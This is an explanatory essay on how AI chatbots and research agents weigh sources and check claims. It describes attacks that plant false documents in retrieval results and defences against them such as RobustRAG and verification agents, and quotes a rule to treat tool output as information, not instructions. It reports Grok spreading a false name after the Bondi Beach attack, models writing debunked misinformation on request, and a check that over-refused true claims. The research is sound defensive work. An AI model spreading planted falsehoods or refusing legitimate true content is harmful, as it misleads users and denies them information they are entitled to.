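The researchers planted one false document for each question and compared several methods under two conditions. In the ideal condition, every Wikipedia document had a credibility score of 10 and every planted document had a score of 1. In the second condition, a language model assigned the scores without knowing which documents were false. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers from Llama 3 8B on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document.

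| Method | Ideal scores | Scores from a model |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility labels in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| Labels, plus exclusion of low scorers | – | 38.6% |
| Less attention to low scorers | 50.8% | 33.4% |
| ReliableRAG, statements only | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| ReliableRAG, full documents | 55.1% | 32.3% |

Without weights, the planted document cut accuracy from 49.9% to 19.3%, nearly the same as the model's score without retrieval (18.9%). All the methods recovered part of the loss. CrAM, the method in the third row, changes the model's internal calculations so that low-scoring text has less influence, which requires access to the model itself.

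The best result fell from 55.1% with ideal scores to 40.3% with scores assigned by a model. That drop is far larger than the difference between ReliableRAG and a plain label in the prompt, so better scores would help more than a better way of using them. The version that passed on full documents had the largest drop, presumably because passing on a document for one credible statement also passes on its false sentences. The model that assigned the scores judged what each text said, which is closer to checking a claim than to rating a source.

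### Weighted votes

In a vote, the system asks the model to answer from each source separately and then compares the answers. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, also estimate how much each source's vote should count, without anyone rating the sources by hand. Their method has five steps:

1. Write a set of test questions and have the model answer each one from every source in turn. Discard answers that the source's text does not support.
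2. Give all N sources a weight of 1.
3. For each question, group answers that mean the same thing, add up the weights behind each group and take the heaviest group as correct.
4. Calculate each source's reliability *w*, the share of its answers that match the answers taken as correct, and give it a new weight of N × w − 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the weights settle.

The formula in step 4 gives a weight of zero to a source that does no better than a random choice among N answers, and a negative weight to one that does worse. When a user asks a question, the system checks sources in order, starting with the most reliable, and takes a vote among the first four that have relevant material. With 1,000 simulated sources, this reduced the text the model had to process by 99.1%, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.8%.

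In one example, the question was when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would begin. Two of six sources gave November 2018 and one gave November 2017. A simple majority vote would choose 2018, which was wrong. The two sources that gave 2018 had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, so their weights were 0.56 and 0.92. The source that gave 2017 had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, enough to win the vote.

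Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on a real X account that posts breaking news. They checked 244 of its posts from January 2025 by hand and found 73.8% of them true. The method, which compared the posts with Google News results, estimated that 66.0% were true. It classified individual posts correctly 79.5% of the time, compared with more than 93% for the statements of two politicians. The researchers attribute the difference to a lack of other sources on recent events. An account that often reports true news first may therefore look less reliable than it is.

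The method estimates reliability from agreement between sources, without checking which answers are true. Suppose five of seven accounts belong to one person, who gives the same false answers from all of them. In the first round, the five outvote the two honest accounts on every question. Their estimated reliability is 1 and that of the honest accounts is 0, so the new weights are 6 and −1, and further rounds change nothing. *CrEst* (2025) estimates credibility from how closely the retrieved documents agree in meaning, which could reward copies in the same way. A liar could also answer the test questions honestly and post the falsehood later. Hwang and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a reliable account is hacked and would keep its high weight until the next update.

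### How many posts equal one newspaper

For a yes-or-no question there is a best set of weights, provided that the sources make their errors independently and neither answer is more likely at the start. A source that is right with probability p should get its log-odds:

weight = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The system adds up the weights on each side and chooses the side with the larger sum. A newspaper that is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20. A post that is right 55% of the time has a weight of 0.20. Ten such posts add up to 2.01, which is less than the newspaper's weight, but eleven add up to 2.21, which is slightly more.

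This seems fair to individuals, because enough of them can outweigh an institution, but it fails when they copy each other. If ten of the eleven posts repeat the first, all eleven together are worth 0.20, and the newspaper should easily outweigh them. A system that counts each account separately still gives them 2.21. With fifty accounts the sum is about 10, and even after subtracting the newspaper's weight, the system would put the odds in favour of the rumour at roughly 2,500 to 1.

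Under the formula for partly dependent sources, k posts whose errors have a correlation of ρ can never count for more than 1/ρ independent posts. With a correlation of only 0.1, the limit is ten. It would take eleven independent posts to outweigh the newspaper, so no number of these correlated posts should do so. Accurate weights for each source are therefore not much use to a system that has no estimate of who copied whom.

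### Answering from each passage alone

Voting can also limit the damage from planted text when nobody knows which sources are reliable. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question from each retrieved passage, or small group of passages, without seeing the others. Software then picks out the keywords in each answer and drops those that appear in too few answers. Finally, the model answers again from the remaining keywords, without the passages. A planted passage can affect only one of the first answers, even if it is forcefully worded or contains a hidden instruction.

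The defence has a mathematical guarantee. For a multiple-choice question, suppose a search returns ten passages and an attacker can plant one, pushing out the lowest-ranked. If six of the nine remaining passages lead to "battery charger" and three to "arson", the planted passage can raise the count for "arson" to four at most, so "battery charger" remains the majority answer. The answer is safe whenever its lead among the untouched passages is greater than the number of planted ones. For free text, the software works out which keywords an attacker could add to the final list and has the model answer from every possible combination. If the worst of these answers is still correct, no planted passage can make the system fail on that question.

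On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when not under attack, and ordinary retrieval 69%. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could guarantee a correct answer under attack, which ordinary retrieval cannot do. In tests with real attacks, RobustRAG cut the attackers' success rate from over 90% to about 10%. Xiang and colleagues mostly allowed one planted passage in ten, assuming that few attackers can take over a whole page of search results.

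RobustRAG can produce a correct answer only if useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones, so it can't help in a data void. "Honest" means only that the attacker did not write the passage. If four neighbours sincerely repeat the rumour about the asylum seekers, RobustRAG counts their posts as honest and may guarantee that an attacker cannot change the false answer.

RobustRAG weights every passage equally. When Hwang and colleagues tested it on sources of varying reliability, it did worse than a simple majority vote among the sources. Xiang and colleagues deliberately left search rank out of RobustRAG because attackers can manipulate it. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) adds rank and other signs of reliability to the same general approach and proves guarantees for the result under certain assumptions.

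### Should posts count for less than institutions?

A weight of 0.40 for posts and 0.75 or 0.90 for institutions rests on an argument like this one:

1. A source should count according to how likely it is to be right about the matter in question.
2. Newspapers and public bodies are right more often than social media users.
3. When a search returns a post, the system knows nothing about the author that would set her apart from other users.
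4. Therefore the post should count for less than an institution's statement.

The second premise is probably true on average, though good figures are scarce. Hwang and colleagues' X account was right more often than either politician, whose statements were true 60.6% and 16.5% of the time. But the politicians' statements came from PolitiFact, which looks for claims that need checking, so the comparison is unfair to them. An average can also hide differences between topics, since a ministry that publishes excellent rainfall statistics may be a poor source on its own mistakes.

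The third premise is the weakest, as a true eyewitness post shows. Suppose a woman who lives opposite the warehouse films smoke coming from the loading bay and posts the video within minutes. Her post and the rumour both get a weight of 0.40, and the rumour ranks higher because it uses the words of the question. The weight doesn't distinguish her from somebody who wasn't there, although the video and its location would. Her low weight doesn't put her post behind a newspaper report, since no newspaper has reported yet.

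Russia's false claim to have taken the village of Volnoye tests the first two premises together. The claim came from its Ministry of Defence, and Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's table gives a government source 0.90. A villager who denied the claim on social media would get 0.40. The ministry was a party to the war and had an obvious reason to exaggerate, so its general record is the wrong basis for weighting this claim. Log-odds weights would at least let witnesses outweigh an official statement. If an official statement is right 90% of the time and an independent video 80% of the time, two videos contradicting the statement have a combined weight of 2.77 against its 2.20.

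Weighting by source can also undervalue an expert's personal account. A fire investigator might explain on X how battery chargers fail, and her agency might publish the same text on its website the next day. The weight would rise from 0.40 to 0.90. Part of that increase is justified, because the agency has confirmed who she is and perhaps checked what she wrote. X's paid checkmark doesn't confirm her identity or show that anyone has checked her post. A link from the agency's site to her account would confirm her identity, and the system could then give more weight to her posts about fires without doing the same for her posts about vaccines.

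In all three cases the low weight is reasonable only as a starting point. A standard way to let a source move away from it is to treat the starting weight as if it came from some number of earlier checks. If a new account starts at 0.40 and that counts as ten checks, then

reliability = (4 + correct posts) / (10 + checked posts)

After 20 checked posts, 18 of them right, the account scores 22/30, or 0.73, nearly the same as an established newspaper. But this depends on someone checking the posts, which never happens for most accounts.

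### False claims on reputable sites

Weighting sources gives people who spread falsehoods a reason to get them onto better-rated sites. In the ranking example, the post with a similarity of 0.90 scored 0.36 and ranked below the report, which scored 0.56. If a site that the system counts as established news copies the post word for word, the copy scores 0.90 × 0.75, or 0.68, and ranks above the report. ChatGPT's citation of an RT article on an Azerbaijani site and the Wikipedia pages that refer to the Pravda network show that claims can travel this way.

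A system could weight a repeated claim by its original source. An article that merely repeats a post would get the lower of the site's weight and the post's, and would get the site's full weight only if the site reported checking the claim itself. This would put the report ahead again, but the system has to detect that the article came from the post, and rewording can hide that.

Weights can also apply to parts of a site. Einarsson and colleagues' reviewers flagged articles from Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site, eight times. All the flags for untrustworthiness were on opinion pieces by members of the public, which Vísir publishes in a separate section. A single weight for the whole site would be either too low for the newsroom's reporting or too high for these opinion pieces.

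### Who sets the ratings

The Icelandic study also shows how easily one person's judgments can influence a public service. Its list of trusted sites came from a fact-checking project that a doctoral student had built with help from language models. The web answers cited that project's site more than any other, and the reviewers flagged 10% of those citations.

Critics often suspect that reliability ratings measure political opinion, and the reviewers' flags could support that suspicion. The reviewers flagged the only two cited outlets whose audiences leaned nationalist, and one of these, Útvarp Saga, drew more flags than any other outlet. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that people who study the EU may favour it, but reply that the reviewers judged sources by editorial standards and that no criterion rewarded a particular conclusion. In a national survey, the public also rated the most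 heavily flagged outlets as less politically independent.

Neither reply settles the matter, because a survey of reputation does not measure accuracy. A difference in ratings between left and right does not prove bias either, since the outlets on one side may make more errors. A fairer test would have checkers from both sides verify a random sample of factual claims from each outlet without seeing the outlet's name. This study has too few flags to support such conclusions, since two reviewers independently flagged a source in only six answers.

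Audits of a chatbot's political balance can also give unstable results. In the original run, the cited outlets had audiences to the right of the population, and the model never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source. A few days later, the researchers repeated the questions with the same model and nearly the same prompt, but had it list its citations in a fixed format. The tilt to the right disappeared, and the model cited RÚV 50 times.

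Companies that own chatbots have their own interests. xAI's instructions to Grok to distrust media opinions and ignore certain critics of Elon Musk were in effect reliability weights. Outside raters also have interests. NewsGuard, for example, sells its ratings. Einarsson and colleagues warn that an approved list gives editorial power to whoever maintains it. They suggest showing readers where material came from, keeping the raters separate from the institution that provides the answers, or letting users choose which sites a search may use. Letting users choose avoids a central judge, but a user who already believes a rumour could choose sites that repeat it.

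### What developers say they do

OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, deal more with which instructions to follow than with how to weigh evidence. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives the order as OpenAI, then the developer, then the user. The blog thezvi quotes the first version, from 2024, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. That version requires a model by default to treat any instructions in quoted text or tool output, which would include search results, as "information rather than instructions".

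This rule deals with prompt injection. The chain of command does not determine how much a model should believe a post about the fire. Search results may be the best evidence in the input, even though instructions in them have no authority.

The companies' statements about evidence are more general. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to rely on reliable sources, Google points to its ordinary ranking systems, and xAI leaves the choice of accounts to developers. In these statements, none of the companies specifies how much weight a post or a newspaper gets, so outsiders have to infer the weights from the models' answers.

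## Checking the claim itself

A reliability weight describes how often a source is right, but even a reliable source can be wrong about a particular event. *Claim verification* means comparing a statement with evidence that doesn't depend on it. The source's record still helps a checker decide how far to trust each piece of evidence. But a checker can accept a stranger's post about smoke in a loading bay because a video supports it, and can decline to repeat a ministry's claim about a captured village because no other evidence supports it.

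### From a draft to a checked answer

Suppose a chatbot has drafted an answer from retrieved posts. It can check the draft in five steps before the user sees it:

1. Split the draft into claims that can be true or false separately, and pick out those that the answer depends on.
2. Trace each claim to its first publication, and note who published it, when, and how that person could have known.
3. Search for independent evidence, including evidence against the claim.
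4. Compare the evidence with the exact claim, including the person, place, date and amount.
5. Assert the claim if the evidence is strong enough, qualify it if the evidence is incomplete, or abstain, which means declining to say whether it is true.

Existing software does much of this. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models find information, scores answers with an open-source program called Loki. Loki splits an answer into claims, decides which are worth checking, writes search queries, retrieves evidence through Google and judges each claim. None of these stages traces a claim to its first publication, and a checker that skips that step could mistake four copies of the Marlow Street rumour for evidence that it is true.

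Some experimental evidence supports splitting the draft. In one of the workplace chats that Pradhan and Goley showed to models, a participant gave a margin of error far too narrow for the sample size. When six models reviewed the claim alone, each caught the error at least 95% of the time. With all four sources in the chat, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the figure in only 12% to 29% of trials, and even then they often followed the participant. Reviewing claims separately can't help with errors that a model doesn't recognise. No model caught an impossible p-value (a measure of statistical significance) more than 23% of the time.

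How strong the evidence should be depends on what an error would cost. Suppose a true statement does an amount of good *b*, a false one does an amount of harm *h*, and silence does neither. If *p* is the probability that the claim is true, asserting it is better than abstaining when

p > h / (b + h)

A correct concert date may do about as much good as a wrong one does harm, so a probability above 50% that the date is correct is enough. If a false accusation against the hostel's residents does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the probability that the accusation is correct has to exceed 99%.

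### A false name at Bondi Beach

On 14 December 2025 two gunmen attacked people at Bondi Beach in Sydney. The bystander who took a gun from one of them was Ahmed al Ahmed, a shopkeeper who had come to Australia from Syria, but many posts credited "Edward Crabtree", a 43-year-old IT professional. Grok at first said that Crabtree wrestled the rifle away despite two gunshot wounds and pinned the attacker down until police arrived. Startup Daily reports that Grok repeated the Crabtree story to several users over about an hour, then said that the man was either Crabtree or Ahmed, and finally called the story fake.

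That answer contains at least three claims that matter: that a bystander disarmed a gunman, that the bystander's name was Crabtree, and that he held the gunman until police came.

The name traces back to an article on thedailyaus.world. According to Full Fact's *Man who tackled Bondi Beach suspect misidentified online*, the site resembled a genuine Australian news outlet, The Daily Aus. DW found that the address had been registered just hours after the attack and that none of the site's articles was more than a day old. AAP FactCheck's *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity* adds that many of the links were dead and that every other news story led to the same page about a supposed carbon emissions target. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* describes how the reporter's photograph changed whenever a visitor reloaded the page.

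A chatbot could have found most of these clues without waiting for a fact-check, since they come from the site itself and from a public register of web addresses. The clues do not show who disarmed the gunman, because a new website can publish accurate news, but they remove the only support for Crabtree's name, which is a reason for the chatbot to abstain.

Naming Ahmed required independent evidence. The premier of New South Wales wrote that he had just met Ahmed, and Australian media also identified him. Video of the attack shows Ahmed pointing the gun at the attacker, who falls and then walks away towards a bridge where the other gunman was. The video therefore supports the claim that a bystander disarmed a gunman but contradicts the claim that he pinned the man down until police came.

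The good sources disagreed about what kind of shop Ahmed owned. DW describes it as a fruit shop, while AAP FactCheck cites a newspaper report that it was a tobacco shop. A checker that assesses each claim separately can state his name and leave out what he sold, but one that only rates whole articles has no obvious way to do this.

Grok also rejected the best evidence, the genuine video. Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes* reports that Grok called it an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree. Other posts wrongly described Ahmed as a Christian or as a native Australian. When Information Age repeated the question later for *Grok lies about Bondi Beach shooting*, Grok named Ahmed and traced the false name to the new website. It may have traced the name itself or found a journalist's account of where it came from.

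### Lateral reading

Professional fact-checkers often judge an unfamiliar website by leaving it to see what others say about it, a practice called *lateral reading*. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. One task compared articles on bullying from two American organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is a professional body with 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which has perhaps 200 to 500 members, broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples, but its site has an official-looking logo and a neutral description of its work.

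The researchers scored each person's conclusion about each site from 0 to 2. For the College's site, the fact-checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16. Most students considered the College the more reliable of the two. Students and historians tended to stay on a site and study its appearance and text. One fact-checker left the College's page after eight seconds and looked the group up on Wikipedia, which linked to newspaper and other reports about it. The fact-checker returned to the article more than a minute later.

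Lateral reading of this kind rates a source, which is only part of checking a claim. SIFT, a method that the digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield developed for students, covers both the source and the claim. Its four moves are to stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims, quotes and media to their original context (Willison, 2025). The last two correspond to the middle steps of the procedure above.

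The practice works only if someone has written about the source. Nobody had written about thedailyaus.world on the day it appeared, though that absence was itself a warning. Searching can also backfire if the results repeat the falsehood. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) cites a paper in *Nature* whose title states that searching online to evaluate misinformation can make it seem more credible.

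A chatbot that searches already looks beyond the original page, but it may pay little attention to where a claim began. Teaching in Higher Ed quotes Caulfield's remark that AI "doesn't naturally think in terms of provenance" and that AI treats provenance as an afterthought. In an exercise he describes in *SIFT for AI*, students ask a chatbot whether a study shows that eating chocolate improves memory. They follow the links, often through an intermediate page, to the journal article and find that its highlights mention flavanols, compounds in cocoa, but not chocolate. They then have the chatbot set out the evidence for a claim beside the rebuttals. They learn most from the journal article because it exists independently of the chatbot's summary.

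*From Questions to Trust Reports* describes a system that automates some of this work. For a given news article, it writes a report on the article's trustworthiness and the questions that a critical reader should ask. The system found more relevant and more trustworthy pages, but its questions and reports only moderately matched what human assessors wanted.

### Political claims and curated evidence

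Chatbots are much better at fact-checking when someone has already gathered the evidence. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Stanford, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The models predicted each verdict by choosing one of PolitiFact's six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answered "Not Enough Information".

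The researchers measured performance with macro F1. For each label, precision *P* is the share of the model's uses of that label that were correct, and recall *R* is the share of claims with that verdict that the model labelled correctly. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro F1 is the average over the six labels, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Condition | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Standard models alone | about 0.1 to 0.3 |
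| With reasoning | 0.06 higher on average |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.50 higher |
| GPT-4o mini with web search | 0.35 higher |
| Gemini models with web search | lower than without |
| GPT-4o with curated summaries | 0.90, up from 0.27 |

The scores in the first row are low partly because a model got no credit for calling a "Mostly True" claim "True". Reasoning helped little, perhaps because the models lacked the facts to reason about. Search greatly improved GPT-4o's score, although DeVerna and colleagues describe the gains from search as moderate overall. Gemini with search rarely cited anything, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in only 14 of its answers.

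For the curated condition, GPT-3.5 summarised about 24,000 PolitiFact articles, and the system supplied the summaries most similar to each claim. This raised macro F1 by 233% on average across the models. The researchers conclude that models are limited mainly by a lack of the right information rather than by their reasoning.

The experiment supports that conclusion less strongly than it appears to, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right article was among the six retrieved for 98% of claims, so a model could score well by finding it and copying the verdict. A chatbot that reliably finds existing fact-checks still saves a good deal of work, because politicians repeat old claims. But the experiment does not show how well a model would judge a claim from evidence without a verdict. Search gave some of the same advantage, because 46% of GPT-4o's answers with search linked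 to the PolitiFact article that contained the verdict.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* also reports that NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the sources the GPT models cited as "Generally Credible", but that the mix leaned to the left. The researchers measured each site's lean by who had shared it on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, on a scale from −1 (only Democrats) to 1 (only Republicans). PolitiFact, the most cited site, scored about −0.3, and the mix still leaned left when they excluded it.

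This measure describes a site's audience, not its accuracy or the slant of its articles. The lean could come from the models, the search engines, or a real difference in how many reliable outlets each side reads. The citation figures alone do not show that the verdicts favoured either party. The cited sources could still make the checks less persuasive to conservatives, who may already distrust them.

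The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may well do better. Most of the claims were old enough for fact-checks to exist, and the study did not test breaking news.

### A search before writing, in eight languages

A check can also come before the draft. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) asked models to write articles asserting claims that fact-checkers had already debunked. The 440 requests came from eight regions, and native speakers translated them so that each existed in eight languages. Unlike someone who asks what caused a fire, the users in this test want a falsehood, but the model needs the same information in both cases.

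Without a check, the models complied most of the time. In a larger test, the researchers varied the country and the people in each request to cover 195 countries. In English, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the article for 65.6% of requests about the United States and 83.3% of those about Eswatini. Compliance tended to be higher for countries with a lower score on the United Nations' Human Development Index, though the correlation was modest (−0.35). GPT-4o complied with 77% of the requests about Cameroon in English, 93% in French and all of them in Urdu.

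The researchers then added a retrieval check. A model turned each request into a search query, the system retrieved five web documents and removed unreliable sites, and the model classified the requested claim as factual or non-factual. If the claim was classified as non-factual, the system instructed the writing model to refuse. This reduced how often misinformation was generated by up to 53%. The classifier was often most accurate when the language matched the region, such as Nepali for claims about Nepal, probably because local outlets had covered those claims. The classifier's accuracy stayed low for Igbo, which has little material online.

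The check also blocked articles about true claims. Without search, the models had written nearly all of these articles, but they refused many more once they had to find support for the claims. Khan and colleagues call this "over-skepticism".

The instructions to the classifier probably contributed. It had to answer "factual" if the documents supported the claim and "non-factual" if they contradicted it, with no other option. If none of five documents mentioned a true event in a Nepali town, either answer would misdescribe the evidence. A third label for missing evidence would let the system say that it could not confirm the event, without calling it false. It would not, however, give Igbo speakers more sources to check claims against.

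### Research agents and a single false document

Research agents run many searches, so they have more chances than an ordinary chatbot to notice that a document is wrong. Two tests from July 2026 show that they often fail to notice.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave agents 100 research tasks and wrote documents that supported a false conclusion for each. They tested two open-source agent systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. A report counted as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion rather than just mentioning it. Without any added documents, no report adopted the false conclusion. With one false document, 54.7% did. More documents raised the rate only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three.

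Agents adopted false claims in 61.0% of reports when the documents were written like academic papers, 53.0% for blogs, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. They were therefore less likely to adopt a false claim from a social media post than from the other formats, but still did so in more than a third of reports.

Timing had an even larger effect. The agent adopted the false claims in 40.5% of reports when the false documents appeared in the first search results, and in 85.5% when they arrived after the last search, just before it wrote its report. Later research apparently displaced some of the early falsehoods. A chatbot that searches once and then answers may be closer to the second situation, since it reads everything just before it writes.

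Five models with web access had each classified every document here as misleading when they examined it separately. The agents' failures therefore resemble those in Pradhan and Goley's chats. Because the documents were selected this way, the test left out subtler falsehoods that the five models would have missed.

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. One was a prompt that told the agent to treat retrieved information as unverified, to look for primary sources or independent ones that did not repeat each other, and to qualify or leave out anything with weak support. The other was an additional agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. It kept the supported claims, corrected the contradicted ones, and qualified or removed the rest.

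| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Verification prompt | 37–57% |
| Second agent | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

The ranges cover the three models, whose results differ widely. Using both defences worked best for two models. For the third, Intern-S1-Pro, the rate fell from 76% to 57% with the prompt alone and to 58% with the second agent alone, but only to 62% with both.

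The second agent used the same model as the original one and searched the same collection, including the false documents. It could therefore retrieve a planted page and accept it as confirmation of a claim that came from that same page. This is another form of the circular check described in the previous sections. Requiring the second agent to find support outside the documents used for the draft, or to use a different search engine, might help, but the study did not test either. A different search engine would still find the falsehood if somebody had planted it widely.

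*DRNOISE* isolates the agent's decision to stop checking. In one of its 100 tasks, the agent has to find which supplier held a safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No truthful document states the answer, so the agent has to combine certificates, schedules and arrival records. Two separate sets of records lead to the right supplier. The researchers then add one ordinary-looking trade review that names the wrong one.

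The four models that did well without the false document lost between 66 and 88 percentage points of accuracy with it. On tasks they had solved without it, they switched to the planted answer 73% to 98% of the time. Rewriting the review as a hedged, anonymous forum post reduced this rate for GPT-5.4 from 84.0% to 54.3%, while presenting it as an official audit made almost no difference.

The researchers call the underlying habit *verification inertia*. An agent tends to accept a direct answer without properly checking it against the records, even when it already has some of them. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches per task without the false document and 4.5 with it. It retrieved a complete set of records for 45 tasks without the document and for 16 with it, though it saw at least one truthful record every time. GPT-5 did not search less in *Synthetic Web*, so agents can also fail without stopping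 early. In two of the runs the researchers examined closely, the agent repeated the false answer after retrieving records that refuted it.

A simplified version of the researchers' mathematical model shows why a mild tendency to stop can do so much damage. Suppose an agent needs *m* further steps to refute a false claim, and before each step there is a probability *s* that it stops and accepts the claim. Then

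chance of accepting the falsehood = 1 − (1 − s)^m

With s = 0.2 and five steps, the chance is about 67%, even if the agent would always answer correctly after finishing. Allowing it more searches doesn't help, because it stops before using them.

With the false document present, a general instruction to verify evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 correct answers out of 100. Two more specific prompts, which told it to distinguish summaries from underlying records, raised the score to 67 and 64. These prompts were written with knowledge of the trick, so they show what the model can do more than how well a real product would resist it. When the researchers put all the records and the false review directly into the input, GPT-5.4 got 91 right, so it could mostly work out the answer once it no longer had to decide whether to keep searching.

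### Delay and breaking news

Checking takes time. Running three searches for each of ten important claims means thirty searches, while Grok on X typically replies in about a minute. Caulfield spent a long weekend using a language model to check 50 claims in an American health report. His most thorough fact-checking prompt uses up the free allowance of some chatbots in about two minutes. Checking only the claims that could harm somebody or change the answer would save much of this effort. In the Marlow Street case, a model would run several searches on the accusation and skip the colour of the warehouse.

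Extra time, a curated database and a second agent don't help in a data void such as the first hour after the fire. The chatbot should still report that the cause is unknown and that the post blaming asylum seekers offers no evidence.

That answer is more useful than a bare refusal. People who ask about a rumour have usually seen it already, and if the chatbot says only that it can't help, the rumour remains their only explanation. The simple formula for abstaining leaves out this harm. When the chatbot abstains, it should also say what would settle the question, such as a statement from the fire investigators, so that people know when to ask again.

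Asking again can help even on the same day. Caulfield told NPR that chatbots usually improve when a user asks them to look again at the evidence and sources. This is his experience as a frequent user, not a measured result. Intern-S1-Pro's results with both defences also suggest that more checking can sometimes make an answer worse.

Pradhan and Goley found that such prompts also reduced trust in valid statistics, by an amount that varied between models. On a scale where 1 means following the disputed source completely, an instruction to check the statistics reduced Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on that source by 0.24 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.05 when they were valid, which seems a reasonable trade. For Sonnet 4.5, the reductions were 0.15 and 0.17, so the instruction reduced reliance on the source slightly more when its statistics were valid.

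### Where the caveat goes

A qualified answer works only if the reader sees the qualification before relying on the claim. When NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed an online petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT wrote that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. Because the answer gives the likely source of the numbers, a reader can judge how far to trust them.

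Meta AI's answer about Ukrainian soldiers in France put its caveat too late, in the sixth paragraph. A reader who stopped after the opening would have come away with a false story and a respectable source for it.

Moving that caveat to the top would have helped only a little, because the caveat presented the story as a genuine magazine report that officials had yet to confirm. Gwara Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that pro-Russian Telegram channels spread the claim on 10 April and attributed it to an investigation by *Le Point*, sometimes with a video carrying the magazine's logo. Tracing the claim to its supposed source would have exposed the false attribution. The answer could then have opened by saying that *Le Point* published no such story and that the claim came from a fake video.
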